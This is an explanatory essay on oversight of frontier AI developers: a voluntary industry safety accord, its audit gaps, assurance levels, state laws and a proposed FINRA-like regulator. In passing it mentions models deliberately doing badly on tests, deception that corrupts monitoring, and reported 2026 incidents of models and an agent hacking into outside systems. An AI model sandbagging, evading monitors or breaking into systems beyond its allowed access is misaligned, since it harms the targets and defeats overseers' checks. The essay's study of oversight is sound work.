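1. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
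2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

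Nobody can enforce the Accord as it stands. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, so the signatures might gain some legal weight. But Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

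The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by that date. The White House listed SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

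Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to test against. The auditor could spend January helping to write the standards, but it would then be checking its own work, the kind of conflict Congress tried to remove after Enron.

### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord is structured much like a company audit, and its parts will be familiar to any bank with an internal audit department. The table compares the two.

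| Part | Company audit | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | Accounts in a prescribed form | Nothing specified |
| Standards for the company | Accounting rules that apply to everyone | Each company's own, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal controls | Required, and managers assess them | First commitment |
| Internal check | Internal audit department | Second commitment |
| Outside auditor | A registered accounting firm | Any "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
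| Board | Independent directors hire the auditor and get its report | Independent directors get the report |
| Publication | Investors see the auditor's opinion | No duty to publish |
| Check on the auditors | PCAOB standards and inspections | None |
| Penalties | Fines, lawsuits, prison | None |

The Accord covers the four parts that a company can set up by itself: controls, an internal check, an outside auditor and a board committee. Its gaps are in the parts that somebody outside the company must set up. The most serious are probably standards and supervision for auditors, because the outside audit is worth little without them.

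Suppose company X hires a firm to spend three weeks trying some harmful requests on its chatbot, while company Y lets another firm read internal documents and interview staff for six months. Both can announce that an independent auditor found no significant problems, and a customer could not tell from the announcements which audit was more thorough. X would also have spent less, so Y would have a reason to hire a cheaper auditor next year.

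Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly criticizes the Accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and outside review of the auditors' quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules for auditors, on the grounds that they would protect careful firms from being undercut.

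Both critics earn a living from audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells the kind of AI assessment her article recommends, and strict qualifications would keep out some of its competitors. The criticism is still correct, and the auditors have some incentive to point out the gap because bad audits would damage the reputation of good ones. Their financial interest matters more in judging the remedy, since a rule that only accredited accounting firms may audit AI companies would suit Schellman but could exclude small research groups that know more about testing models.

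The regular meetings between the companies could produce common standards. However, rivals who agree on when to hold back a product risk breaking competition law, and Thomas points out that Congress would have to grant an exception, as it did for finance. The task force might also fill some of the gap. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and it began a 120-day study of AI policy on 15 October, which should end around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that no new laws or rules came up at the first meeting.

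### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing*, eight months before the Accord. They propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety and security claims, and that every audit be given one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means the auditors took less on trust.

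| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with safety filters on and off; written statements by the company | Gaps between the documents and real practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing power; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
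| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Two auditors might both report "no evidence of dangerous hacking ability". At AAL-1, this means that a small team tried for three weeks to get the model to help with hacking and failed. At AAL-2, the auditors would also have tried to reproduce some of the company's own test results, tested the model with every safeguard removed, checked that the version they tested is the one on sale, and looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests.

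Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company is honest. They can find mistakes and carelessness, but they would probably miss a model trained in secret. At AAL-3 the auditors can account for the computing power. If a company's chips did a certain amount of work last year and its known training and services explain only 80% of that, something else used the rest. This resembles asking customers what they owe, because it tests the company's claims against a record that is hard to fake. When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

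Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Money is not an obstacle, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Skilled people are scarcer than money. They call their own cost figures very uncertain, and some work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as METR and UL Solutions.

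The levels would solve the problem of companies X and Y with little extra work, because each company would only have to print the level next to the result. But the levels don't define what counts as safe enough, so an AAL-3 audit could show with great confidence that a company meets a low standard.

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. New York City's hiring law shows why such a body is worth having. The law requires independent auditors, but the city had little idea whether employers were using them. The body would be most useful from AAL-2 upwards, where much of the evidence is confidential and outsiders cannot repeat the auditors' work.

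### Illinois and the other state laws

Some US states have put related duties into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

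Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it requires large developers to have an annual independent audit. It is the first state law to do so, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The six signatories of the Accord, by contrast, could in principle drop their auditors next spring.

A published framework also gives the auditor a public claim to test, which the Accord does not. But the company writes the claim, and once companies expect an audit, their lawyers will probably prefer promises that are easy to keep. Almost any test would satisfy a promise to "test for biological risks before release", while it is much harder to keep a promise to withhold a model if it helps biology graduates get twice as far with a practice task as a search engine does. Accounting avoids this problem because companies must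 follow set rules on what their accounts show. A state that requires audits may therefore also have to set minimum content for the frameworks.

The first Accord audits should be under way long before 2028, so Illinois could learn from them. It would learn much more if the companies published the results.

### A FINRA for AI

A body like FINRA could supply the common standards and supervision that the Accord lacks. Thomas proposed one in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in a June white paper under the name "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested a US standards body modelled on FINRA, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. He hoped to have it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's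 Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had proved effective, taking part would become a condition of selling a model in the US.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, as 杨 reports in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. Amodei still wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

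Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was weighing an independent regulator to vet models with industry input (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Industry would pay for the regulator, which would answer to the SEC. The report did not specify what the regulator would test or what the SEC's role would be. The plan followed complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI about restrictions the government had placed on their models in June.

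The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. No such body seems to exist in early December 2026, so Hassabis will almost certainly miss the target. The companies instead have the Accord's promise of regular meetings.

### Objections to industry-funded oversight

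Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with how credit-rating agencies earn money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that bundled mortgages into bonds paid an agency to rate them, and it could switch to a competitor if it expected a better rating there. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis.

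The comparison with rating agencies is serious, but it fits the Accord's auditors better than a FINRA-style body. The damage in the ratings business came from issuers both paying the agencies and choosing among them. Brokers pay for FINRA, but they cannot move to a more lenient regulator, and neither could AI companies if membership were compulsory. An auditor whom the company picks, pays and can replace next year is much closer to Moody's. Financial auditors are in the same position, but finance relies on independent directors and PCAOB inspections to limit the damage, while the Accord has only the directors.

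Three proposals would further reduce AI companies' financial influence over their oversight. Thomas would charge the firms that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten the budget. Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to define what "safe" means, but let companies pay for shared testing tools. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3. All three would probably help, but keeping industry money out of standard-setting seems the most important, because a lenient standard affects every later test.

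Companies also gain influence from their size. FINRA has 3,000 members, and if it bars one, customers move to another. A similar body for frontier AI might have a dozen. Barring one of them could cut off millions of users and a good part of the economy, so the threat would be less credible. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, among which a fraudster like Madoff can hide. Having fewer members would make fraud easier to detect, but not easier to punish. Lighter penalties, such as extra tests for one model, would be easier to use and so more credible.

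Another safeguard is a board with a majority of independent members. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would keep a similar majority. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire interests of their own.

Unlike FINRA, the expert body might also have to handle military secrets, because tests of a model's hacking skills could produce them. Its early access to every leading model would make it an obvious target for spies. The SEC has long supervised self-regulators but lacks the technical staff and security clearances for this work, so Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

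Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public oversight. Thomas largely agrees, since the supervisor in that design could order the body to write a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the result was inadequate. They disagree mostly about what will happen in practice. These safeguards all need an act of Congress, and without one, the industry's part of the design may be the only part that gets built. The Accord is some evidence for Steele's worry, because it leaves the companies to agree on safety standards among themselves and gives nobody the power to overrule them.

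### Auditing the company instead of the model

Bank validators test a model, New York's hiring auditors test a tool, and an examiner can check a single refused loan. An audit under the Accord would look at the developer as a whole. The auditor wouldn't need a list of uses, so it wouldn't matter that a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. The auditor would also have individual decisions to check, in this case decisions to release models. A company might release ten models a year, and for each of them an auditor can read who objected, what the tests found and who gave the final approval.

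Brundage and colleagues give four ways in which a sound test of one model can mislead people about the company:

- The company may have other, riskier versions, such as internal models with fewer safeguards.
- Its settings may change after the test, for example when it gives the model a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together.
- A well-protected public service may sit next to poorly protected files from which a thief could steal the model itself.

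The incidents of 2026 support this. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems from test environments that were connected to the internet by mistake. Tests of the version on sale would not have found that. At OpenAI, staff had raised concerns about model security months before one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites. An auditor who interviewed staff would have had a good chance of hearing those concerns. But finding either problem would take an audit at AAL-2 or higher. A three-week audit of one chatbot would satisfy the Accord but would probably have missed both.

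The drawback is that auditors can end up checking procedures and learning little about results. Suppose a developer's filter flags suspicious conversations, and company rules require a person to review each one within 24 hours. The auditor draws 60 flagged conversations at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them on time. If staff had been late in more than 5% of cases, the chance of such a clean sample would be less than 5%, so the auditor can reasonably conclude that the review process works as designed. But the filter may still flag only half of the dangerous conversations, and a sample of flagged ones can't reveal that. To find out, the auditor would have to send dangerous requests through the system and count how many the filter caught, and would then need a standard for what share is acceptable.

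Company auditors have the same problem with controls, but they also check the accounts themselves. If a control fails to catch false invoices, the auditors may still discover that money is missing when they write to customers. AI safety has no single set of figures, like the accounts, that shows how things turned out. It also has no common unit, so nobody can add a leaked password to a slightly biased summary and compare the total with a threshold, as an accountant can with errors of $2 million and $9 million.

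An audit of the developer also provides no information about most of the people sector rules were written to protect. If a recruiter uses a chatbot to reject an applicant, the applicant can't tell from a clean report on the chatbot's developer whether the rejection was fair. The recruiter's employer made the decision, and the Accord does not cover employers.

Audits could still help deployers indirectly. Software companies already commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines their security controls, so that each customer doesn't have to. Desai describes a new service that combines such a report with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A bank that cannot get answers from a large developer could ask for a report of this kind and learn whether the developer gives notice before it replaces a model. The bank would still have to test the assistant in its own app.
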